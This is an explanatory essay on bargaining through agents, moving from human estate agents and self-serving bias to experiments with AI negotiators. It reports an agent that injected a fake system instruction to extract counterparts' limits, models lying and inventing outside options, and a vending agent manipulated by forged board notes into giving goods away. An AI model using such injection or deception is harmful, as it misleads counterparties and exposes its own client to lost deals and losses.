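Whether the owner gains depends on the size of both effects. Suppose she would sell 90% of the time on her own, with an average surplus of $10,000 per sale, for an expected surplus of $9,000. If an agent raises the average surplus per sale to $12,000, she comes out ahead, before paying him, only if he closes more than 75% of the time.

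The fee itself may cause some of the extra impasses. An owner who would accept $280,000 without an agent needs about $297,900 if she has to pay a 6% commission, so she can't sell to a buyer whose limit is $290,000. Bazerman and colleagues also found that commissions were lower when the bargaining range was smaller, which would make sense if agents cut their fees to save difficult sales. A service that charges car buyers $40 a month creates much less of this problem.

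Similarly, Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found in their experiment that agents wasted substantially more of the available gains than principals did when bargaining for themselves. They suggest that bargaining often breaks down outside the laboratory, though it usually works very well face-to-face in the laboratory, because people outside it usually bargain through agents.

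*Negotiation Processes As Sources of (And Solutions To) Interorganizational Conflict* (Lingo, Fisher and McGinn, 2012) explains that agents must also keep their credibility with the people they represent while building a working relationship with the other side. It cites experiments in which agents used threats and pressure to show concern for their constituents. A client who hears about a concession afterwards may see it as disloyalty, even if it saved the deal.

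*Extreme Leaders As Negotiation Anchors* (King, Schneer and Zeckhauser, 2022) examined voting in the United States Congress since 1900. When a party chose a leader with extreme views, the laws that passed were closer to what its median member wanted, but fewer laws passed. Members also mentioned extreme leaders more favourably in newsletters to their constituents. In effect, the party accepted a lower agreement rate in exchange for better terms, although other conditions in those years could also have reduced the number of laws.

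Not every study finds that agents are tougher. *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015) used a game in which one side proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. When principals had to hire agents to make the proposals, the agents offered significantly more than principals did when making their own.

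Earlier experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in *Self-interest Through Delegation*, found nearly the reverse. Agents decided how much of a principal's money to share with a recipient, who often got close to nothing. Choy and colleagues conclude that the responder's power to reject and the agent's contract can both greatly affect the outcome. It seems plausible that an agent will take everything for his client when nobody can stop him, and become more generous when a refusal would lose him his fee or his next job. A car dealer can always refuse, so Choy and colleagues' game is the closer comparison for an AI buying a car.

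### Why good deals fail

Both agents and principals lose deals because they misjudge what they are entitled to. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to see whatever favours one's own side as fair or likely. In some experiments, people read the same documents about a legal dispute and predicted what a judge would award. Those playing the plaintiff predicted awards almost twice as high, on average, as those playing the defendant.

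Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested the remedy of having negotiators list the weaknesses in their own case before talks. They gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle, with one student in each pair suing the other for $100,000. Each pair had half an hour to settle before a judge's ruling took effect, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees. Half the pairs had to list their weaknesses first.

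| | Ordinary preparation | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The sample was small, with about nine failures in one group and one in the other, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the gap in predictions averaged $41,800 among the pairs that failed to settle and $6,562 among those that settled, which supports the explanation.

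Warning people about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier experiments. Participants expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Babcock and colleagues also doubt that experience would correct it, because someone who keeps getting worse verdicts than he expected may blame the judges.

Both students in each pair listed their weaknesses, so the result doesn't show that one side would benefit from doing this alone. A buyer's AI that examines the weaknesses in its position may lose fewer deals, but if the dealer remains overconfident, the AI may also concede more. It would do better to check whether it is overestimating or underestimating its position, including by looking for reasons the dealer might be more eager to sell than he appears.

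According to Stark and Milyavsky, earlier research found that lawyers and law students become overconfident and self-serving when they take on a representative's role. Their own study randomly assigned 468 law students to one side or the other of a simulated injury case to test whether people who dislike ambiguity are more susceptible to these biases. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study in which experienced negotiators for Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards also showed signs of self-serving bias.

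A negotiator can also lose a good deal by giving offence. An ambitious first offer often helps because it acts as an anchor, pulling later offers towards it. But *Starting high and ending with nothing* (Schweinsberg et al., 2012) reports two experiments in which extreme first offers offended people and caused them to walk away. A $7,500 bid for the used car might therefore lower the final price, or it might make the owner stop answering.

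Timid first offers can also lead to worse terms, and a poor outside option can cause them. *Anchors weigh more than power* (2015) found that negotiators with no alternative felt less powerful than those with a weak one, but made more ambitious first offers and got better results. The weak alternative had acted as an anchor. Similarly, a buyer who keeps thinking about a similar car at $9,600 might open too close to that price, even though it should affect only her decision to walk away.

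A formal ultimatum may lead the other side to take more risk. Under California's "998" procedure, a party that refuses a formal settlement offer and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. Kiser and colleagues found that defendants erred in 46% of the cases where only the plaintiff had made such an offer, compared with 22% where neither side had. They suspect that the penalty encourages gambling, although it is meant to encourage settlement. But formal offers may also be more reasonable, so refusing them would more often be a mistake even if defendants behaved no differently.

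All of these causes also affect experienced negotiators with more at stake. In the wholesale car auctions where Larsen found so many missed trades, buyers and sellers negotiate every week, usually through a mediator from the auction house, and a small dealer's stock and profit may depend on the result. Larsen's estimate doesn't show how many of the missed trades came from overconfidence or offence.

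People also make the opposite mistake and accept deals they should refuse. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* reports two experiments with a property deal in which both parties would have done better to walk away. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely to walk away than people negotiating alone. Any remedy for avoidable impasse should still let a negotiator refuse a deal like that.

### Which of these faults could an AI inherit?

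An AI earns no commission, but its developer can create the same distortion through training. If training rewards closed deals, it will push the AI towards accepting $9,200, much as a percentage commission pushes an estate agent towards an early sale. If it rewards average savings on completed purchases, the AI will learn to refuse ordinary deals that would lower its score, an effect similar to that of the commission that starts at $298,000. Saving effort should be a weaker reason for an AI to close early, because ten more days of viewings take real effort from an estate agent, whereas another week of emails costs a software company very little.

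Pride should also matter less on the AI's side. It has no reputation among colleagues to protect and no reason to resent a low offer, although a model trained on human writing may imitate people who have both. The dealer can still take offence. An AI that sends extreme opening bids because it loses nothing by doing so may drive away human sellers as quickly as a rude buyer would.

An AI negotiator could face the same pressure to look loyal if clients read the transcripts and rate the service. A refusal followed by a firm message looks like effort on the client's behalf, while a sensible concession can look weak. Clients might then give higher ratings to the kind of bargaining that constituents reward in human representatives.

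Overconfidence seems the fault most likely to carry over from human agents to an AI. A buyer's AI starts with her account of what the car is worth and an instruction to act for her, which is close to the situation that biases law students. To counter this, it could easily list the weaknesses in her position before every refusal. Judging by the human evidence, telling it to avoid bias is less likely to help much, though a model might respond differently than people do.

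An AI could also keep better records than any lawyer or estate agent, but those records would have the same gaps. Kiser and colleagues could calculate what refusing a settlement cost only because a court later made an award. When a car dealer stops replying, there is no award to compare with the refused offer, but the AI could at least check the listing a week later. If the car is still listed at $9,000, the buyer may get another chance, and the developer learns that the buyer had not yet lost the car through this refusal.

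## What have experiments shown about tough and accommodating AI negotiators?

Researchers can test whether a tougher AI negotiator does better by changing a few lines of its instructions and repeating the same negotiation thousands of times, which isn't possible with a real house sale. The largest experiment of this kind began as a competition at MIT in February 2025. Each participant wrote a prompt, the instructions that tell a language model how to behave, and their agents then negotiated against everyone else's. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

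### The MIT competition

In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, so there were 64,262 negotiations over the table and 38,612 in each of the other three exercises, or 180,098 in total. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Their prompts opened with a standard instruction to forget anything the model had learned about negotiation and rely on the participant's advice.

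That advice varied widely. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all, and then use what it learned by listening to get every bit of value out of the deal.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious price or using a good outside option. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with the model's.

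In the furniture sales, an agent's result was its surplus over its outside option, or zero after an impasse. In the contract exercises, it earned 500 points for an impasse and at most 3,500 for a deal. Between 25% and 37% of negotiations ended in impasse, depending on the exercise. The table below uses the regression results to estimate how outcomes differed between agents 50 points apart in warmth or dominance, with the other score held fixed. "Unclear" marks estimates too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

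| Exercise | Average result | +50 warmth, all negotiations | +50 warmth, deals only | +50 dominance, all negotiations | +50 dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | Unclear (−$1) | Unclear (+$0.50) |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | Unclear (−$1) | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | Unclear (+26) | +28 |
| Rental | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | Unclear (−17) | Unclear (+10) |

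Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they generally earned less from each one. In the chair sale, 50 more points of warmth was associated with a deal rate roughly ten percentage points higher, but rounding in the published figures makes this estimate imprecise. In the table sale, warmth was associated with a gain of $6 per attempt for the client, even though it appears as a $6 loss when only completed sales are counted.

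Dominant agents earned more per deal in the chair and employment exercises, and they didn't clearly lose more deals in any of the four exercises. Regressions that separate dominance from coldness link the lost deals to coldness. In the popular account, by contrast, toughness itself causes impasse. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, writes that aggressive agents were more likely to drive a negotiation into an impasse, and MIT Sloan notes that other agents routinely walked away from "The Art of the Deal", an agent that was cold as well as dominant.

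The popular summaries also leave out the price bargaining result. In the chair sale, dominance was associated with as much extra surplus as warmth was, even when every impasse was counted as zero. In the table sale, dominance made no clear difference. A client who wants a good price therefore has some reason to ask for a firm but polite negotiator. "Therapist 2.0" combined the two and did well at both reaching deals and claiming value.

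Vaccaro and colleagues tracked how 157 people changed their prompts between rounds. After the table sale, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant, even though warmth had helped in that sale and dominance had not.

### Why warmth may not be the cause

These results are correlations between prompts and outcomes. Participants were not randomly assigned to write warm or cold prompts, and someone who thinks to mention empathy may also give better advice about prices. The definition of dominance included knowing how to open and how to respond to counter-offers, so a high dominance score may partly reflect useful bargaining advice of any kind. A direct test would change only a prompt's tone.

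Warm agents may also have bargained harder than their earnings per deal suggest. Suppose a warm agent and a cold one get the same prices from easy-going counterparties, but only the warm one can also close deals with aggressive counterparties, on less profitable terms. The warm agent will then earn less per deal on average, even though it conceded no more than the cold agent did to the counterparties both could deal with.

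Warmth and dominance together also explained only about 0.2% of the variation in surplus across individual chair negotiations. A $3 effect on an average of $28 still matters to a firm running thousands of negotiations, but one client would hardly notice it among everything else that affects her price.

The most successful agents relied heavily on other techniques. The overall winner, "NegoMate", reasoned through its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before making offers, and kept that reasoning hidden. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final, and promised to keep the answers private. Many complied. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% on its counterparts' ratings of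 how the negotiation felt. A car dealer could use the same trick to get a buyer's limit from the buyer's AI.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is rude. A family that has to sell its car before moving abroad might put up with a cold AI, but a dealer with three other interested customers probably would not.

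### When rejected offers pay

A second experiment seems to favour tougher bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three players coloured chips to trade. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for every other colour. Without conversing, players took turns proposing trades, three each, which the other two could accept or refuse.

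Two language models from May 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), a purpose-built Bayesian agent, and 216 people played the same games. The Bayesian agent starts by treating every possible set of private values as equally likely. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, calculated the same way as the car buyer's best final offer. After each acceptance or refusal, it rules out the values that don't fit the response and recalculates.

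| Players | Share of the maximum possible group gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused. People tended to propose equal swaps. The language models made cautious proposals, which other copies of the same model usually accepted. They sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. By giving chips away early, the models lost the chance to make better trades later.

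The used-car example shows how an AI can be refused often and still get good results. Suppose the AI may make a second offer if the seller refuses the first, and the seller accepts any price above his minimum without waiting for a better one. His minimum is again equally likely to be any figure from $7,000 to $10,000, and the buyer's limit is $10,000. The AI's best plan depends on how often a refusal ends the talks.

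| Chance that a refusal ends the talks | Best first offer | Sellers who refuse it | Deals in the end | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8,000 | 67% | 67% | $1,000 |
| 50% | $8,286 | 57% | 57% | $857 |
| 100% | $8,500 | 50% | 50% | $750 |

If talks always continue after a refusal, the AI should open lower and expect more refusals, but it closes more deals in the end. When a seller refuses $8,000, the AI loses little and learns that the seller's minimum is higher, so it can offer $9,000 next. If a refusal always ends the talks, the AI loses two thirds of sellers with the same opening offer.

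Qian and colleagues' chip game resembles the first row. Players couldn't walk out, take offence or trade with somebody else, and a refusal used up only one of nine turns. In the MIT competition, the agents' instructions included a reminder that they could leave, and about a third of the final-round negotiations ended without a deal. An agent can therefore be right to ask for a lot in the chip game but to focus on keeping the other side negotiating in the MIT exercises. Bargaining with a used-car dealer falls between the two, since he will usually answer a low bid but may sell to another customer before the buyer bids again.

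The two studies also measure different things. Warmth is mostly a matter of tone. The Bayesian agents played a game without words and were tough only about terms, so a polite AI could make the same demands.

Qian and colleagues also added up the gains of the whole group, and each kind of player traded only with its own kind. The Bayesian agents accepted any trade that left them even slightly better off, so they never refused a hard bargainer's offer out of resentment. People might well refuse such offers, or start to bargain harder themselves. The study therefore doesn't show what a Bayesian agent would earn for its client against a human seller.

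### Mistakes in both directions

Some AI negotiators have been too tough and too soft in the same experiment. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The models were GPT-3.5, from 2022; OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, from April 2025; GPT-4o-mini; two DeepSeek models; and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The seller was given the wholesale cost, and the buyer was given a budget that ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

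Sellers faced the same choice between deals and margins as the three imaginary car buyers. GPT-4o-mini made the highest average profit per sale but closed too few sales. GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed more, but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and earned the highest total profit of any model, 13.3 times that of GPT-3.5.

Buyers often became too accommodating when they had money to spare. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest, although buyers were always told to get the lowest possible price. Some models paid more than the retail price. This usually happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price towards that figure. DeepSeek's models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 avoided this mistake.

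When budgets were low, some buyers had the reverse problem and kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its minimum, until the negotiation reached the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most. The buyer should have accepted the minimum if it was within the budget. Otherwise, the buyer lost only time by continuing, but it should have told its client that the price was too high so that she could look elsewhere.

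Buyers also exceeded their budgets, in 0.4% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 2.7% for o3 and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Sellers sometimes sold below cost, particularly when the buyer's budget was too low for any sensible deal.

Limits are harder for an AI to respect when it has to work them out itself. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain over a wholesale order. The buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low but not exactly how much it would sell, so it had to calculate what the order was worth. GPT-4o-mini had almost never exceeded a stated budget in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but 36% of its negotiations in this one ended in loss-making contracts. In about four fifths of the loss-making deals across all models, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

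The MIT competition used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Its agents probably made fewer such errors in the furniture sales because they knew their outside options. But some of the effects Vaccaro and colleagues measured may reflect how GPT-4o-mini responds to friendly or forceful messages, and a stronger model might respond differently.

### Stronger models against a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu tested models of different strength from three companies in 9,840 negotiations. The flagships were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, all from late 2025. The weakest group consisted of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, both from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025.

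They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs correctly as offers arrive. This equilibrium predicts how soon rational bargainers would agree and how they would divide the surplus. Both sides' prompts included the rate at which a deal lost value with each round of delay, and neither side had an outside option worth anything.

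| | Equilibrium | Flagship models | Weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Average rounds | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 100% | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Share of possible surplus, after delay | 96.4% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| Loss-making deals | None | 0.0% | 19.2% |

The flagship models avoided bad deals and found nearly all the available surplus, but they took so long that they did no better than the weakest models once delay was counted against them. Qwen3-Max found 98.7% of the surplus but kept only 51% of it after delay, the lowest share of any model. The loss from each round was an assumption in the prompt, since the models actually exchange messages in seconds. But a client who pays for taxis while her AI haggles does lose money by waiting.

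Holding out earned one side more when Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. As the seller, GPT-5.2 took 0.43 rounds longer to agree than GPT-5-mini did in that role, and earned $931 on average compared with $680. Every negotiation still ended in a deal. The other side had no alternative deal, so the experiment shows what a negotiator can gain by holding out when this takes time but hardly ever loses the deal. It doesn't show how GPT-5.2 would fare against a dealer with another customer.

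The models were also too accommodating when they were in the stronger position. In one setting where delay hurt the seller much more than the buyer, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 91% of the surplus, but AI buyers got only 71%. When delay hurt the buyer more, AI buyers got 40% instead of the predicted 13%. Both results are closer to an even split than the equilibrium, perhaps because the models learned from people who treat even splits as fair. This tendency helps clients in a weak bargaining position but hurts those in a strong one.

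Results also varied with the model's maker. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 70% of the surplus with Qwen models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. The same AI might therefore serve a buyer much better or worse than a seller. Liang and Xu don't identify the cause, but their results mean that a provider can't assume a model is equally tough in both roles.

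*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a similar lean among OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-mini favoured the buyer and GPT-4.1-nano the seller, whatever the circumstances. According to the paper's abstract, better models did not negotiate better, which conflicts with Liang and Xu's results. But its four models were all small ones from 2024 and 2025, so it compared a much narrower range of ability than Liang and Xu did.

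### Knowing what the other side wants

An AI that understands the seller should be able to press for concessions on the terms he cares about least and give way on those he cares about most. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this on a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. They used Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, and repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

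The models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but having a list of the other side's preferences didn't reliably improve a model's result. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal deal, a seller with the buyer's list averaged 0.40 per deal, compared with 0.45 when neither side had a list. The seller used the list mainly to give the buyer what she wanted, without asking for much in return.

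When the seller was more accommodating, the buyer's average per completed deal rose from 0.65 to 0.72, but the share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. With failures counted as zero, the buyer's average barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56, while the seller's fell from 0.39 to 0.31. Chance could explain part of the rise in failures, since each condition had only 100 negotiations, but the more accommodating seller apparently didn't produce more agreements.

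The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each side name a concession and a demand before every offer. When both sides knew each other's preferences, this requirement raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient. Each proposal looked sensible, but the models didn't connect it to a plan for later rounds.

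Better information about the dealer may therefore help a car buyer's AI little unless the AI can also use it, for example by offering same-day collection in exchange for a discount. The sellers in this experiment often made similar concessions without asking for anything in return.

### The newest models and human opponents

Some newer models bargain well enough to compete with trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used cases from an MBA negotiation course at an American business school. In one case, a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of students found an average of 87% of the possible joint surplus. Two copies of GPT-5, from August 2025, averaged 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, averaged 80%.

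Adding a program that tracked what the other side wanted and planned each round raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90% but made little difference to GPT-5. With the program, no model did significantly worse than the students. These results are more encouraging than those from Cosentino and colleagues' attempt to structure each offer, possibly because the program planned ahead as well as stating a trade. But the two studies used different models and cases, so their results are only loosely comparable.

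A large joint surplus doesn't show much about whether an AI is tough enough for its own client, since two accommodating negotiators could reach one by telling each other everything. The students therefore also bargained against AI opponents. In a property sale over price alone, with students as the seller, 82 of 89 negotiations ended in a deal. In another job negotiation, held just after the students received special coaching for it, 51 of 55 did. GPT-5 matched or outperformed the students overall. However, the researchers had first removed models that failed to walk away when no good deal existed, so the results come from a selected group of models.

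Strong models also lied often. *PieArena* reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *LLM Rationalis?* found that models invented outside options, o4-mini most of all. An invented offer from another dealer might bring a car's price down, but if the seller tells the buyer to take that offer, the AI must either back down or lose the car. The client may not know she is running this risk of impasse.

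The most recent results come from *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026), in which 18 models each ran a simulated business for a year and bought stock from suppliers. Accepting every supplier's first quote would have kept 50% of the bargaining range for the business. The models kept between 60% (Kimi K2.6) and 81% (Claude Opus 4.7). Agreement rates were too high to distinguish the models, but they exclude the 11% of negotiations that a model opened and never returned to. The models also bought least from the suppliers that conceded least, so, as with CarEdge's savings, the completed purchases may make the bargaining look better than it was. Even these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

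People may also bargain differently once they learn how an AI negotiates. Qian and colleagues suggest that someone who realises her opponent is a language model that tends to concede may reasonably become more aggressive.

When Vaccaro and colleagues wrote an early account of the MIT competition, 259 people had completed 1,550 negotiations with participants' agents. People's impressions of the agents correlated moderately, at 0.54, with other AIs' impressions, so an agent that makes a bad impression on other AIs will probably make one on people too. The correlation doesn't establish that people would walk away as often as AIs do. The people in these experiments also had little to lose by walking away. The MBA students were bargaining over invented jobs and property, and Qian and colleagues' participants earned an average of about $8 from their trades.

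## What has happened when AI agents bargained with real money?

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a market in which, unlike in those experiments, people gave up real possessions and kept what was bought for them. It recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office, gave each a budget of $100, and let its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them.

### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into a prompt for that person's own agent. The agents then bargained in ordinary English in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a program called on them in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could intervene once the market opened, and the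 agents never went back to their clients for advice or approval. Anthropic says it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out, and the participants didn't learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about the results of all four. They then brought in their goods and exchanged them. The agents in that market had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, for items ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls.

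One participant, Rowan, wanted a bicycle, and his agent advertised that it had up to $100 to spend. A colleague's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for $75, Rowan's agent bid $55, and they settled on $65. Announcing a budget before anyone had named a price cost some AI buyers money in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, but it may have done little harm here because everyone started with the same $100. In another of the four markets, a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

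### What a stronger model was worth

Chance decided who got which model in the two mixed markets, so Anthropic could estimate what the stronger one was worth to its clients.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (could be chance) |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher |
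| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower |

These differences are large for such a small market. The average participant took part in five or six deals per market, and half of all items sold for $12 or less. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk the price down to $35.

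A tougher negotiator usually gets better prices by giving up some deals. The stronger model's clients got better prices and more deals, so they didn't have to accept a higher risk of impasse to get better terms. Anyone choosing an AI negotiator should probably choose the model before deciding how hard it should push.

The price estimates come only from completed sales, though, and Anthropic warns that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities. If so, part of their advantage came from choosing keen buyers rather than from haggling. That distinction matters to a woman who wants one particular car, because her AI can't look for an easier seller. The price advantage would also vanish if everybody had the same model, because any extra money an Opus seller gets comes from the buyer.

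The clients of the weaker model mostly did not notice. Twenty-eight people had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other. When they ranked the results, 17 put their Opus market higher and 11 their Haiku market. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06.

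With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest preference. But participants could compare what four sets of agents had done with the same belongings, which a real client can't do. Someone who sells a bike for $38 through a commercial service has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

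### Did it pay to ask for a tough agent?

Participants chose their agents' bargaining style. One asked his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews afterwards and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers' goods sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, before bargaining began. To allow for this, Anthropic looked at where each sale price fell between the seller's minimum and asking price. On this measure, the advantage of aggressive instructions shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive instructions also had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or, when buyers gave them, on the price paid.

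The correction is reasonable, but it might remove too much. Suppose two agents are each selling a lamp with a minimum price of $20. One asks $60 and gets $40, and the other asks $40 and gets $30. Both sales fall halfway between the minimum and the asking price, so by this measure the agents did equally well. That is right if the first lamp is nicer. But if the lamps are identical, the first agent earned an extra $10 by asking for more, which is a large part of what people mean by tough bargaining. The ruby sold for more when the agent asked for more, although that is a single item and the two agents differed in other ways.

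An effect may be sizeable even if the result isn't statistically significant. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more per item, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about $4 either way. Asking for an aggressive agent could therefore have cost buyers more than $4 an item or saved them more than $3, which is more than they saved by having Opus. For the chance of selling an item, the margin is about 13 percentage points either way, so aggressive agents could also have lost sellers a serious number of deals.

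Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. The evidence about models is better, because they were assigned at random and many people had both models. People who asked for aggressive agents may have owned different things or wanted them for different reasons. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed. In the MIT competition, dominant prompts were also associated with better results in one of the two furniture sales.

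### What a friendly market leaves out

A participant whose agent bargained too hard had very little to lose. If her lamp didn't sell, she kept it. If she missed out on one item, she could try for hundreds of others, and she was spending money Anthropic had given her. All the agents were Claude models acting for colleagues who had volunteered, so none of them faced a dealer with another customer waiting or a stranger who might take offence. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The lack of a clear penalty for tough bargaining in these conditions is weak evidence about how much it could hurt a family trying to buy a house.

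The sales figures also don't measure how often talks failed when a deal was possible. Over 60% of the more than 500 items listed in the real market went unsold, but many of those may have attracted no interest. Counting the failed talks that could have ended in a deal would require checking whether each buyer was willing to pay at least the seller's minimum. The interviews covered both buying and selling prices, so the experiment's records might allow at least a rough estimate.

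The market is better evidence that agents can make many small deals that their clients find acceptable, without consulting them on each one. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But some purchases were odd. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A second snowboard is usually worth much less to its owner than the first, though Anthropic was impressed that the agent had guessed his taste so well. The agent was wrong about what the deal was worth to him, and better haggling wouldn't have fixed that. This is only one case, but the agent was working from the sort of short interview that a commercial service might well use.

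An agent can fare very differently among people who want to exploit it, as another Anthropic experiment shows. In Project Vend, an AI agent called Claudius ran a small vending business, first at Anthropic and then in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which draws on the newspaper's account, nearly 70 journalists talked to it. They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, the second time with forged notes from a board meeting. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in the red.

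Journalists testing an agent are not typical customers, so this is weak evidence of how often real buyers would succeed. But a shop that gives away a games console loses everything it paid for the console, not just the profit it would lose by refusing an offer. An agent that faces hostile counterparties may need to be firm more to avoid disastrous deals than to get better terms.

### Companies with thousands of suppliers

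Large companies use AI negotiators to buy from their suppliers. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone among those that run them at scale and says the resulting contracts are binding. These facts don't show how often suppliers agree or how much they give up.

Typically, the company decides what it wants, such as a discount or more time to pay, and what it could offer in return, such as a longer contract. The software then exchanges messages with each supplier within those limits. The title of the PYMNTS article refers to the number of deals, which is more than any human team could handle. On a small contract, a buyer's working day may cost more than the discount he could win, so without the software nobody would negotiate it.

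This changes what a buyer loses in an impasse. If a supplier refuses a discount, the company can often keep buying on the existing terms, so it loses only the discount. The used-car buyer has no existing terms to return to, so if her talks fail, she doesn't get the car.

Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year with each of 1,000 small suppliers, and its AI can ask them all for a discount of either 2% or 5%. Suppose also that 70% would agree to the smaller discount and 40% to the larger one. Of those who refuse, one in twenty would be annoyed enough to stop supplying the company, and replacing each one would cost $3,000.

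| | Ask for 2% off | Ask for 5% off |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers who agree | 700 | 400 |
| Saving on their contracts | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Suppliers who leave | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of replacing them | $45,000 | $90,000 |
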